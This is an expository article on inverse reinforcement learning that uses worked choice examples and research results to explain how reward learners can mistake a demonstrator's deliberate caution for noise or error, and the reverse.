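# Telling deliberate caution apart from error when inferring goals from behavior

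## Basic terms for inferring goals from behavior

Some computer systems learn what people want by watching what they do. Suppose one observes a driver who keeps four seconds behind the car ahead on a dry highway, when two seconds would give the best balance of time and safety on average. Other cars slip into the space, and the driver gets home a little later. The driver may want the gap as protection for the rare times when the car in front brakes hard. Or the gap may be a habit from driving lessons that the driver would drop after a moment's thought. The behavior looks the same either way, but a system that later drives for this person should keep the gap if the driver wants it and shorten it if it is only a habit.

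### Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

The usual mathematical description of a task like driving is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (here, the positions and speeds of the two cars), a set of actions (brake, hold, accelerate), the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function and a discount factor. The reward function assigns a number to each state and action, such as a small penalty for every minute on the road and a very large one for a collision. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the cars got there.

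A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the average total discounted reward the agent receives if it takes action a in state s and chooses well from then on.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a learner instead observes a demonstrator, the person or agent whose behavior serves as data, and infers the reward function that the demonstrator is pursuing. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". An optimal demonstrator makes no mistakes, so every quirk of its behavior is evidence about what it wants.

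A learner could copy the actions without inferring a reward, which is called imitation learning. The case for inferring a reward is that it carries over to new situations. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Rawat and Rust (2026) give an example in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the machine-learning work and a parallel literature in economics. A simulated four-legged "ant" trained by imitation failed completely when experimenters disabled two of its legs, whereas an ant trained on an inferred reward learned a new crawling gait. Similarly, copying the driver's four-second gap gives no guidance for an icy road, but a reward that weighs lost minutes against collisions does, provided the weights are right.

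Those weights are hard to set by hand, and Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) gives driving as an example. Inferring them from behavior now works at scale. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that used 110 million trips to estimate how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and that improved route quality by 16–24%.

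### The Boltzmann model

Real demonstrators are inconsistent. The same driver, in what looks like the same state, follows closely on Monday and hangs back on Tuesday. A strictly optimal policy generally picks one action per state and gives every other action a probability of zero, so a single lapse would be enough to rule out the true reward function. Researchers therefore let the demonstrator choose at random, with better options more likely. The usual formula is the Boltzmann model:

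P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

The denominator sums over all available actions b so that the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β (beta) sets the precision of the choice. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and when β is large the demonstrator picks the best action almost every time. Cundy and Filan (2018) explain in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a modeler raises β to describe a more rational human and lowers it for a less rational one.

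Take the driver again and suppose that, counting both the time saved and the small chance of a crash, the two-second gap has an average value of 10 and the four-second gap a value of 9. With β = 1, the probability of the long gap is

exp(9) / (exp(9) + exp(10)) = 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 0.27.

With β = 3 the probability of hanging back falls to about 0.05, and with β = 0 it is one half. It never rises above one half, so a learner that holds these values fixed can explain a driver who nearly always hangs back only by treating the driver as extremely noisy. The formula also depends only on β times the difference in value, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged. An estimate of β therefore means little until the scale of the rewards is fixed.

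Researchers interpret the randomness in this formula differently. In the economists' version, which uses a noise scale σ equal to 1/β, the person always picks the best option, and the choice looks random only because the observer cannot see everything the person is weighing. Rawat and Rust point out that in Bayesian IRL, an early machine-learning version, the randomness is a failure to optimize. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) also treats the Boltzmann model as describing someone unable to optimize the true reward. For a one-off choice, the two versions give identical probabilities. So if a driver hangs back 27% of the time, the formula fits equally well whether the driver has reasons the observer cannot see on those days or makes mistakes.

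Maximum-entropy IRL made this exponential form standard in IRL. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed it in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to model the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Many different reward functions can explain the same routes; a reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes any route optimal. To resolve this ambiguity, they considered all the probability distributions over routes that reproduce the drivers' average use of each kind of road and turn, and chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds the fewest assumptions beyond the data. In that distribution, the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its reward. They fitted the model to trips from 25 drivers covering more than 100,000 miles. On held-out trips, its predicted routes matched about 79% of the distance that drivers actually covered, against 72% for a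 model in which everyone takes the fastest route.

This method is fairly safe to use on a road map, because a driver who turns left does end up on the left-hand road. Rawat and Rust note that the 2008 version has a bias toward risk-seeking when outcomes are random, a flaw that matters for anyone studying caution. It weights an action by the average of the exponentiated rewards, when it should exponentiate the average reward. Compare a sure reward of 1 with an even chance of 0 or 2. The averages are equal, but the sure reward gets a weight of e ≈ 2.72 and the gamble a weight of (1 + e²)/2 ≈ 4.19, so the model predicts that people will gamble 61% of the time. A corrected version that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2010 removes the bias and predicts 50%.

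The Boltzmann model is also the default well outside driving. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard model of human decisions in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that trains AI models on people's judgments of which of two outputs is better. The paper objects that a fixed β treats every departure from the reward as "uniform stochastic noise" and so cannot represent a systematic bias. The objection also applies to careful drivers, because their departures nearly all go in the same direction.

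### Caution and error

Caution here means choosing a lower average payoff to reduce the chance or size of a bad outcome. An error is a choice the demonstrator would change if it understood the options and optimized perfectly for its own aims. Both can look like the same shortfall to an observer who scores behavior by average payoff.

Whether a choice is cautious depends on what the demonstrator is trying to achieve, while whether it is an error depends on what the demonstrator would do with full understanding. Neither depends on the observer's idea of good driving. A driver who hangs back because they dread collisions more than the observer thinks sensible has not made an error. Errors can also make driving look less careful, as when a driver underestimates stopping distances.

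Few would dispute that people err in this sense. Cundy and Filan observe that people make choices they admit are suboptimal, and attribute this to weak willpower, preferences that change over time and poor foresight. They also give a more ordinary example. A person who needs to cross a city considers only walking or taking a taxi, because those have worked before. Borrowing a friend's bicycle would be faster, but the person doesn't think of it, so choosing a taxi would not reflect a particular liking for taxis.

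A single act can be both cautious and mistaken. Suppose a driver dislikes collisions enough to want a three-second gap, given how often cars ahead actually brake hard. The driver believes hard braking is ten times as common as it is, and so keeps a four-second gap. The increase from two seconds to three is caution, and the increase from three to four is error. With better information, the driver would shorten the gap to three seconds but no further. A learner that classifies each whole action as either caution or error will misinterpret this driver.

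### Attitudes to risk and to unknown probabilities

A risk-neutral agent cares only about the average payoff, so it is indifferent between $50 for certain and a coin flip for $100 or nothing. A risk-neutral driver may still keep a long following distance. If a crash is bad enough, the long gap may have the highest average payoff, and keeping it then gives up no average payoff, so it is not caution in the sense above. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) say that most IRL methods assume risk-neutral demonstrators, although people are often far from risk-neutral. They tested an alternative on ten people following an erratic car in a driving simulator.

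Expected utility theory, which economists have used since the 1940s, loosens the assumption that people maximize their average payoff. A utility function is a curve that gives the value of each payoff to a person, and the person maximizes the average of that value. If the curve is a straight line, the person is risk-neutral. If it is concave, so that each extra dollar adds less than the one before, the person is risk-averse. For example, if utility is the square root of the payoff in dollars, a coin flip for $100 or nothing has an average utility of ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5, the same as $25 in hand. This person will take a sure $30 over the coin flip, which is worth $50 on average, and would do so again even after someone explained the odds. A learner that assumes a straight line will record the choice as a $20 mistake.

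Expected utility still assumes that the person has a probability for every outcome. Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of options whose probabilities are unknown. The classic illustration comes from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 100 red and black balls in a proportion you don't know, and another holds exactly 50 of each. You win $100 if you draw the winning color. Most of the people Ellsberg questioned preferred to draw from the urn with the known mix, both when red was the winning color and when black was.

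No single probability fits both answers. Let p be the probability that a person assigns to drawing red from the unknown urn. Preferring the known urn for red implies that p is less than one half. Preferring it for black implies that 1 − p is less than one half, so p must be more than one half. Changing the utility function does not remove the contradiction, because both bets have the same two prizes. Ellsberg also reports that people will pay much less to draw from the unknown urn, even after seeing a small, evenly split sample from it.

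Ellsberg gathered these answers informally, and later results are more mixed. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analyzed the investment choices of 154 people who knew the probability of one outcome but not of the other two. They found only mild ambiguity aversion on average. A model that allows for ambiguity aversion was the better fit for 43% of the people, and a model in which the person treats all three outcomes as equally likely was the better fit for 45%. A learner therefore cannot assume that any particular demonstrator is ambiguity averse.

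Preferring the known urn breaks the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, under which a rational person acts as if every event had a definite probability. Ellsberg asked people to reconsider their choices in light of these axioms. Some decided they had made a mistake and changed their answers, so their original choice was an error by their own standards. Others saw the conflict and kept their choices, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last tested him. Ellsberg calls this behavior "deliberate and orderly". These people don't expect the worst, but they act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates. Both groups had originally made the same pair of bets, so an observer who saw only those bets could not have distinguished the first group's error from the second group's caution.

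### Two ways to misread a demonstrator

A learner can mistake caution for error. It then concludes that the driver who kept a four-second gap was aiming for two seconds and kept missing, so it leaves a two-second gap itself. On most days the passenger gets home sooner and notices nothing wrong. The harm comes when the car ahead stops suddenly, because the driver had accepted longer trips to guard against that.

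A learner can also mistake error for caution. It then writes the driver's false belief about braking, or the leftover habit, into the reward function as if the driver valued it, and will give up other things for it in situations where the driver never would. Cundy and Filan warn of the same mistake in their example of a traveler, where a naive learner would conclude that the traveler likes sitting in taxis.

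Avoiding one of these mistakes tends to make the other more likely. A learner that treats every departure from the highest average payoff as noise discards safety margins that people chose on purpose. If it instead treats every departure as intended, it returns to IRL's original assumption that behavior is optimal, and it learns the driver's bad habits along with the good ones.

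## How a standard learner turns caution into noise

A learner that combines the Boltzmann model with average payoffs has no parameter for caution, so it must account for a cautious person's behavior by treating the person as noisier, changing the payoffs, or giving the person's choices less weight. A single choice between two options can show how each of these goes wrong.

Option S always gives a reward of 8. Option R gives 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, so it averages 9. A demonstrator faces this choice 100 times and picks S 95 times. S is like the driver's long gap, and R is like the short gap, which usually saves time but occasionally ends badly.

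Expected utility theory can explain this person's choices. Let the utility of nothing be 0 and the utility of 10 be 1. R then has an average utility of 0.9, and anyone whose utility for 8 is above 0.9 will prefer S. The square-root curve used earlier for the coin flip gives 8 a utility of 0.894, so a slightly more bent curve is enough. The choices could also come from a mistake, such as believing that R pays off only three times in four. The standard learner cannot represent either explanation.

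That learner is still commonly used. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the Boltzmann model to demonstrations, comparisons between two courses of action, and emergency stops.

### Case 1: known payoffs, fitted precision

Suppose the engineer knows the payoffs and estimates only β. S is worth 1 less than R on average, the same difference as between the driver's two gaps, so P(S) = 1 / (1 + e^β), which again cannot exceed one half. The demonstrator chose S 95% of the time, so the best fit is β = 0, and the fitted model treats the choices as random. The learner therefore relies on the known payoffs alone and picks R every time, accepting the one-in-ten chance of nothing that the demonstrator gave up some average payoff to avoid.

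The estimate can also prevent learning in other tasks. Suppose the engineer reuses the estimate β = 0 in a second task, where the payoffs are unknown. Every reward function then makes every action equally likely, so the learner can't infer anything about the payoffs from what this person does.

The estimate sits exactly on the edge of the permitted range, which is usually a sign that the model is wrong. Someone flipping a fair coin would pick S at least 95 times in 100 with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻²³. Allowing negative values moves the best fit to β = −2.94, which describes someone who prefers lower payoffs. That can't be right either, since this demonstrator would presumably take a certain 10 over a certain 8, but it does show that the choices are orderly.

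### Case 2: fixed precision, fitted cost of failure

Many methods don't estimate β at all. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, observe that earlier work often leaves it out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. Suppose the engineer does this and lets the learner infer the payoff of failure, x. R is now worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1x = 9 + 0.1x on average. To match the 95 choices of S, the learner needs

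8 − (9 + 0.1x) = ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94,

which gives x ≈ −39.4.

This learner picks S, as the demonstrator does, but if failure really yields nothing, it picks S for the wrong reason, so its choices can differ from the demonstrator's when the options change. Given a choice between that same failure for certain and a certain loss of 30, the learner will take the loss. The demonstrator would take the failure, because it was only avoiding a gamble.

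The figure of −39.4 also depends on β, which the engineer chose for convenience. For any fixed β, the estimate is x = −10 − 29.4/β, which is about −69 at β = 0.5 and −12.9 at β = 10. As β grows without limit, the choice of S implies only that S is worth at least as much as R, which holds whenever x is −10 or lower.

Checking the fit will not help here, because the model reproduces the 95 choices exactly. The engineer can instead compare the estimate with any independent record of the losses from failure, or refit with a different β and see whether the estimate changes. Changing how often R fails is even more informative. If R fails 4% of the time instead of 10%, the fitted model predicts an almost even split between S and R, and at 2% it predicts S only 27% of the time. If the demonstrator still picks S nine times in ten at 2%, those choices contradict the estimate.

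### Case 3: pooled data

Engineers often pool data from many people. Suppose nine bolder people also face the choice 100 times each, and each picks R 85 times. The pool then contains 770 choices of R and 230 of S. With the payoffs known, the best fit is β ≈ 1.2, a plausible value for people who usually choose correctly and sometimes make mistakes.

When the engineer next cleans the data, a routine that down-weights outliers reduces the influence of the cautious demonstrator's choices, because they are improbable under the fitted model. If the routine removes those choices altogether, β rises to about 1.7 and the average prediction error on the remaining data (the negative log-probability of each choice) falls from 0.54 to 0.42, so the model has improved by the usual measures. The learner then picks R, using a model of human preferences that no longer includes anyone who would have objected.

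To catch this, the engineer has to check who made the discarded choices. If everyone chose S by mistake equally often, each of the ten people would have made about 23 of those choices, but one person made 95. This supposed outlier is also the most consistent person in the sample, having chosen the same option 95 times, while each of the others chose their usual option 85 times.

Some methods filter out noisy demonstrations, and others reweight them. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* lets β vary from one comparison to the next, so that judgments likely to reflect a bias count for less in the reward model. This improves on a uniform β if the procedure for spotting bias is accurate. If the procedure flags a preference for safe answers as a bias, the method will give those judgments less weight and reproduce Case 3.

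### Simulated people with known biases

The harm that the wrong model does in practice is hard to measure on real people, because nobody can look up their true reward functions. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) therefore simulated demonstrators whose rewards and biases they knew. They started from the standard recursive calculation of long-run value and altered one part of it at a time. For example, they shortened the planning horizon to simulate myopia, and changed the perceived odds to simulate optimism or pessimism.

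They ran these demonstrators in 20 small random decision problems, each with 64 possible reward functions, and measured how much probability a learner gave to the true one. A learner with the correct model of the bias did well. One that assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 10 did worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its initial beliefs. The learner's model mattered far more than which bias the demonstrator had.

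One of their examples, set on a small grid, works much like Case 2. A short-sighted demonstrator walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond its planning horizon. The Boltzmann learner doesn't allow for short-sightedness, so it infers that the nearby reward is almost as large as the distant one. In both cases the learner explains behavior that comes from the person's decision process by changing the reward function.

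In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength still beat the Boltzmann learner. Even mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for another did less harm than assuming there was none. This suggests that a rough model of someone's risk attitude may be much better than none, although Chan and colleagues did not test that directly.

They also found that biased behavior can reveal more than perfect behavior, provided the learner models the bias correctly. In a simulated driving task, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much it valued speed, so the learner could infer almost nothing from its behavior. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if it cared enough about speed, which revealed that preference. In the random problems, every type of bias but one had some setting that made behavior more informative than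 perfect rationality. The exception was the distorted view of gains and losses that produces loss aversion, so this advantage may not extend to learning from cautious people.

In these experiments, Chan and colleagues call a person irrational if their policy has a lower average payoff than the best one. By this definition, someone who picks S after careful thought is irrational, and so is someone who misread the odds. So the experiments show how using the wrong model of a departure from the best policy hurts inference, but they can't show which departures are mistakes.

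### Fitting β to biased people

Ghosal and colleagues asked whether a better value of β could make up for a wrong model. They gave a simulated person a known reward function to pursue and fitted β to the resulting behavior. Then they used that β to infer an unknown reward and compared the result with what they got using the default, β = 1.

The fitted value helped when the person was short-sighted or paid attention only to the most intense moments, though the learner often still did much worse than one with the true model of the bias. It made no difference when the person was an optimist or a pessimist. The pessimist test is the closest to the S-versus-R example. The pessimist multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(τ × value), with τ below zero, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. With τ = −0.1, the pessimist treats the chance that R pays 10 as 0.77 instead of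 0.9. R then seems to average 7.7, so the pessimist prefers S.

Ghosal and colleagues trace the failure to two causes. First, the best β for an optimist or pessimist varied with the reward function, so a value fitted on one task did not carry over to the next. Second, when the bias was extreme, the Boltzmann model could not closely match the behavior under any reward function. All the candidates fitted about equally badly, so the learner had no basis for choosing among them.

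This calibration procedure produces Case 1 when the person is cautious. The engineer supplies the payoffs, the person plays safe, and the procedure returns β = 0.

The same experiments showed that overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. In the S-versus-R example, each choice of S has a probability of 0.27 under the true payoffs if β is 1, but only about 0.00005 if β is 10. A learner certain that β is 10 will therefore abandon the true payoffs after very few such choices. Ghosal and colleagues advise engineers to err on the low side. But when the demonstrator is cautious, a lower β also makes the learner give less weight to the choices that express the caution.

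In a study with seven people, fitting β improved inference from demonstrations, which were hard to give through a slippery control interface. It helped little with comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Ghosal and colleagues still warn against treating all human behavior as Boltzmann-rational, especially where safety is at stake.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) extends the idea by fitting a separate β for each feature of the task. A low value means that the demonstrations provide little information about that feature, perhaps because the person wasn't paying attention to it. The robot then asks for more demonstrations that highlight that feature. It could still mistake a cautious driver for one who is inattentive to travel time, but the request at least gives the driver a chance to correct the mistake.

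### Consistency as evidence

A fitted β also doesn't capture that the demonstrator makes the same choice nearly every time. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) point out in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* that the standard model treats repeated choices as independent once the rewards are known. With β = 1 and known payoffs, the model gives S a 27% probability on the first round and the same probability on the 101st, even after the demonstrator has chosen S in 95 of the first 100 rounds.

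Their alternative applies the exponential formula to whole policies instead of single courses of action. A person's policy has a probability proportional to exp(β × its average total reward), and each observed action updates the learner's beliefs about which policy the person follows. As a simplified example, suppose each person habitually chooses either S or R and departs from that habit 5% of the time. The formula gives the S habit an initial probability of 27%. One observed choice of S raises this to about 87%, and a second raises it to more than 99%.

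Laidlaw and Dragan tested the full model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook soup together. The standard Boltzmann model predicted the players' next moves no better than chance in all three kitchens. The full model did almost as well as one trained by imitation on much more human data, even though it had to adapt to each player within a game of less than three minutes.

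This solves the prediction problem in the S-versus-R example but not the interpretation problem. The model soon predicts that the demonstrator will pick S, but it still assigns S a value 1 lower than R. Laidlaw and Dragan call the behavior they want to capture "systematic suboptimality", and their experiments take the reward function as given. A robot with this model could work smoothly alongside a cautious person while treating the caution as a systematic error.

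### When small modeling errors stay small

No model of human behavior will be exact. If even a slight inaccuracy could ruin the inferred reward, there would be little point in adding risk attitudes to the model, because it would still be slightly wrong. Two groups of researchers have studied mathematically whether small errors can do this much damage, and their conclusions sound contradictory.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, first show that for any problem with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, they can construct a demonstrator whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the learner's model, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The construction is contrived because it distorts the demonstrator's behavior at exactly the actions that appear in the data.

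Their second result is more hopeful. It uses a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that as the reward changes, the log-probability of each action curves downward everywhere by at least some fixed amount c. It therefore has a single peak and no flat stretches. Under that condition, and assuming that only one reward function fits best,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true behavior and the model.

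The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The guaranteed limit on the error shrinks as the divergence shrinks.

Case 2 fits this prediction. A mildly cautious person picks S 30% of the time, where the model with the true payoffs predicts 27%. The divergence is about 0.002, and the learner infers that failure is worth −1.5 instead of 0, which is a tolerable mistake. For the person who picks S 95% of the time, the divergence is about 1.06, more than 400 times as large, and the inferred value is −39.4. Both values change smoothly between the first person and the second, and the large error in the reward comes from a large error in the model.

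Hong and colleagues found the same smooth pattern in experiments. Some used simulated people who were short-sighted, still learning, or wrong about how their surroundings worked. Another used recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the learner's model step by step from near-perfect play toward real human play, the learner's estimate of where the players were trying to land steadily improved. But all of these people were making mistakes, and none of the experiments tested deliberate caution.

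### When they do not

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which errors a learner can tolerate however much data it has. They prove that a Boltzmann learner is guaranteed to find the right optimal policies only if the demonstrator takes the highest-value action more often than any other. If that condition holds, the demonstrator's noise can follow almost any pattern. A person who picks S 95 times in 100 breaks the condition if R has the higher value, and more data will not help.

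A stricter standard requires the learner to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann model then tolerates only errors in β. This is consistent with Case 2, where changing β moved the value of failure from −39.4 to −12.9, because both values rank S above R in the original task. But the two values can lead to different choices when the odds change. If R fails 5% of the time, a learner that values failure at −39.4 still picks S, while one that values it at −12.9 switches to R.

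In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how large the errors can get, using a distance between reward functions that runs from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1. They prove that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor, or in the probabilities of what happens after each action, can push this distance to 0.5 or more, at which point the two reward functions have almost nothing in common. Small differences in behavior can have the same effect. A person who picks S 51% of the time behaves almost exactly like one who picks it 49% of the time, but a Boltzmann learner infers that they have opposite preferences.

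R shows how a tiny error in the odds can have such an effect. Suppose success is worth 1,010 and failure is worth −9,000. The average is 0.9 × 1,010 − 0.1 × 9,000 = 9, the same as before, so a risk-neutral demonstrator would behave identically under either set of payoffs. If the chance of success is 0.91 instead of 0.90, the average rises from 9 to 9.1 with the original payoffs, but to 109 with the inflated ones. A learner that can't tell the two sets apart therefore can't determine how much a one-point change in the odds affects the average.

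Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the same ambiguity affects even a learner with a perfect model of the person. If the learner infers a reward in one environment and applies it in another with different odds, no guarantee carries over. This weakens the case for inferring a reward instead of copying the behavior.

The two sets of results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Skalse and Abate consider what could happen across all possible reward functions, including ones with huge payoffs that cancel out. Hong and colleagues rule out such problems by assuming a single best-fitting reward and a well-behaved demonstrator. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have no single best-fitting reward, and that nobody has shown how often demonstrators are well-behaved in the required sense.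 They also object to measuring error by the squared distance between reward parameters, since two reward functions can be numerically close yet rank every policy in opposite order. Hong and colleagues concede part of this, giving a simple navigation problem that violates their condition and warning that relying on the bound where it doesn't apply could be catastrophic.

An engineer can rule out many of the worst cases by restricting the rewards the learner may consider. Case 2 does this by fixing the payoff for success at 10, which excludes the inflated payoffs above. Skalse and Abate agree that restrictions can help, but only if the true reward is among those that remain. When the demonstrator is cautious, the learner's options usually don't include the true explanation. The hopeful theorem does not help here, because a risk-neutral model of a very cautious person is not a small error.

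A learner that assumes less about the person can infer less from their behavior. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies a demonstrator who is still learning the task, and assumes only that the person's average regret, the shortfall from the best policy, shrinks toward zero. Under that assumption, an observer can generally infer only which action the person prefers in each state. Inferring how strong those preferences are takes a stronger assumption, such as the Boltzmann model. The alternative is to learn the link between rewards and behavior from data, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) does.

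### Comparisons under risk

The work so far has mostly concerned demonstrations, but the same problem arises when people say which of two options they prefer. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) study it for a robot that moves among pedestrians, where collisions are rare but serious. The standard learner assumes that people weigh each outcome by its true probability. Their alternative uses cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioral economics in which people give extra weight to rare outcomes and feel losses more strongly than gains.

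Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated typical values for this theory's parameters. With those values and the weighting formula that Tung and colleagues use, a 90% chance counts as if it were about 78%. Option R then scores 5.89 and option S scores 6.23. A learner with these settings can match the 95 choices of S with β at about 8.5, without treating the demonstrator as random or moving the payoff of failure from zero.

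Tung and colleagues generated comparisons from simulated users and trained both kinds of learner on them. The robot chose among seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left, and the researchers simulated each action 50 times per scene to get a spread of outcomes. They scored the outcomes on five features, including the clearance from pedestrians and the number of collisions. The learners had to infer the weight the simulated user gave each feature, and the researchers then tested the learners' choices in new scenes.

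When the users followed prospect theory, the learner that allowed for it did substantially better. The standard learner's error stayed higher, apparently because it accounted for the users' risk attitudes by distorting the feature weights, the mistake in Case 2. When the users were risk-neutral, the standard learner did better, because the more flexible learner's extra parameters gave it more ways to err and it needed more data. So it isn't safe to assume that everyone is risk-sensitive.

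Tung and colleagues have not yet tested the method on people. They also measure error against the simulated user's own choice, so a robot counts as successful when it gives rare collisions the same exaggerated weight that the user does. That is the right standard if the extra weight expresses how much the user wants to avoid collisions, but if the user has misjudged how often collisions happen, the robot has learned the user's mistake.

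## Rival explanations of a cautious act, and why behavior alone cannot choose between them

A person who picks S 95 times in 100 may dislike the gamble, misjudge its odds, or know something about it that the engineer doesn't. The difference matters to a helper, a system that will later choose for the person, because these explanations call for different choices.

### Seven reasons to pick S

Option S always pays 8, while option R pays 10 nine times in ten and nothing otherwise. At least seven explanations could account for a steady preference for S.

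| Explanation | When it favors S | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|
| Concave utility | A sure 8 is worth more than 90% of the utility of 10 | Pick S, and apply the same curve to other gambles |
| Unseen cost of failure | Failing costs the person more than 10, on top of the lost prize | Pick S, unless it can remove the cost |
| Rule or constraint | A promise, law or contract forbids a 10% chance of nothing | Pick S at any payoff while the rule applies |
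| False belief | The person thinks R fails more than 20% of the time, but it fails 10% | Explain the true odds and pick R |
| Private knowledge | R really does fail more than 20% of the time | Pick S and correct its own figure |
| Longer horizon | Failure also ends later opportunities | Pick S early on and R near the end |
| Slip or habit | The person would pick R after a moment's thought | Pick R |

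In the original task, a helper that copies the person is right under most of these explanations. When circumstances change, the right choice depends on which explanation is true. Suppose the unseen cost is that the person's employer fires anyone whose gamble fails. A helper that can take the gamble in its own name should pick R, because nobody then loses a job. If the person has a concave utility function instead, the helper should still pick S, because the person still receives the payoff. If a rule forbids the gamble, S remains the right choice even when R's prize rises from 10 to 1,000, whereas a person with a mildly concave utility function would then prefer R.

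False belief and private knowledge are also hard to separate because in both cases the person thinks R fails more than one time in five, makes the same choices, and would give the same answer if asked about the odds. The only difference is how often R actually fails. Two drivers may both keep a long gap because they think their brakes are worn, and only one of them may be right. An engineer who studies the drivers without inspecting the brakes can't tell which. The engineer's 10% failure rate for R is also an estimate, so if the person disagrees with it, that is some evidence against both views.

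Steinhardt and Evans warn, in an essay on IRL with misspecified models, that a learner that is wrong about what a person knows will infer false preferences to compensate. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed may infer that they like walking. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects. The learner can also be wrong about which actions were available, and so infer that a person rejected an option they never had.

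Steinhardt and Evans also ask whether a pilot who hits back at an attacker by reflex has revealed anything about his values. The same question arises when a driver stamps on the brake. Software that records the stamp as a choice relies on the assumption that it reveals something about the driver's values, and no amount of driving data will show whether that assumption is right.

### A longer horizon

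Suppose the person plays ten rounds, and a failure pays nothing and ends the game. Always choosing S earns 80. Someone who always chooses R collects the prize in a given round only if every gamble so far has succeeded, so the average total is

10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 58.6.

The best policy for a risk-neutral person is to pick S for the first eight rounds and R for the last two, which earns 81.1 on average. Let V be the average amount the person can still earn after the current round. Then S is worth 8 + V, and R is worth 0.9 × (10 + V) = 9 + 0.9V, so R is better only when V is below 10. In the last round, V is 0, so R is worth 9 and S is worth 8. In the round before that, V is 9, so R is worth 17.1 and S is worth 17. In every earlier round, V is at least 17.1, so S is better.

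The person sacrificed nothing, so this isn't caution, but an observer who scores each round separately would count eight sacrifices of 1 each. A helper should play the ten-round game the same way but pick R if it faces the choice only once. If the recording stops after round eight, nothing in it distinguishes this person from one with a concave utility function.

Recordings of behavior often stop before a plan is complete. Steinhardt and Evans point out that internet companies have many short snapshots of different people but few complete records of one person carrying out a plan. A long record can mislead too. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work will predict 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the plan but has some details slightly wrong may score lower, so choosing the model that predicts best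 can mean choosing the wrong explanation.

They also simulated a person who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. After six days of delay, a learner that assumed the person acted optimally apart from random noise was very confident that the person didn't care about the paper. When the person finished it on the ninth day, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the learner attributed the whole sequence to noise. A learner that allowed for people overweighting immediate costs never became confident that the person didn't care.

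### Any reward can fit any behavior

Longer recordings and better knowledge of the person's situation would settle some of these cases. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) identifies an ambiguity that remains even with unlimited data. The paper assumes that the learner knows the environment and the person's policy perfectly, and can therefore already predict every action.

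They describe a person by a pair, a reward function r and a planner p. The planner is the process that turns a reward function into a policy, including all the person's biases. A pair fits the person's policy π if p(r) = π. The learner knows π and has to infer r, which means separating what the person wants from the errors they make in pursuing it.

They prove that for every policy π and every reward function r, there is a planner p such that p(r) = π. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The policy therefore rules out no reward function. Paul Christiano had made a similar argument in 2015.

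Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) are less serious. Doubling every reward doesn't change a person's preferences, and observing the person in enough different environments can resolve much of the rest, provided the person acts optimally. If the planner is also unknown, the person's behavior in each new environment has as many explanations as before.

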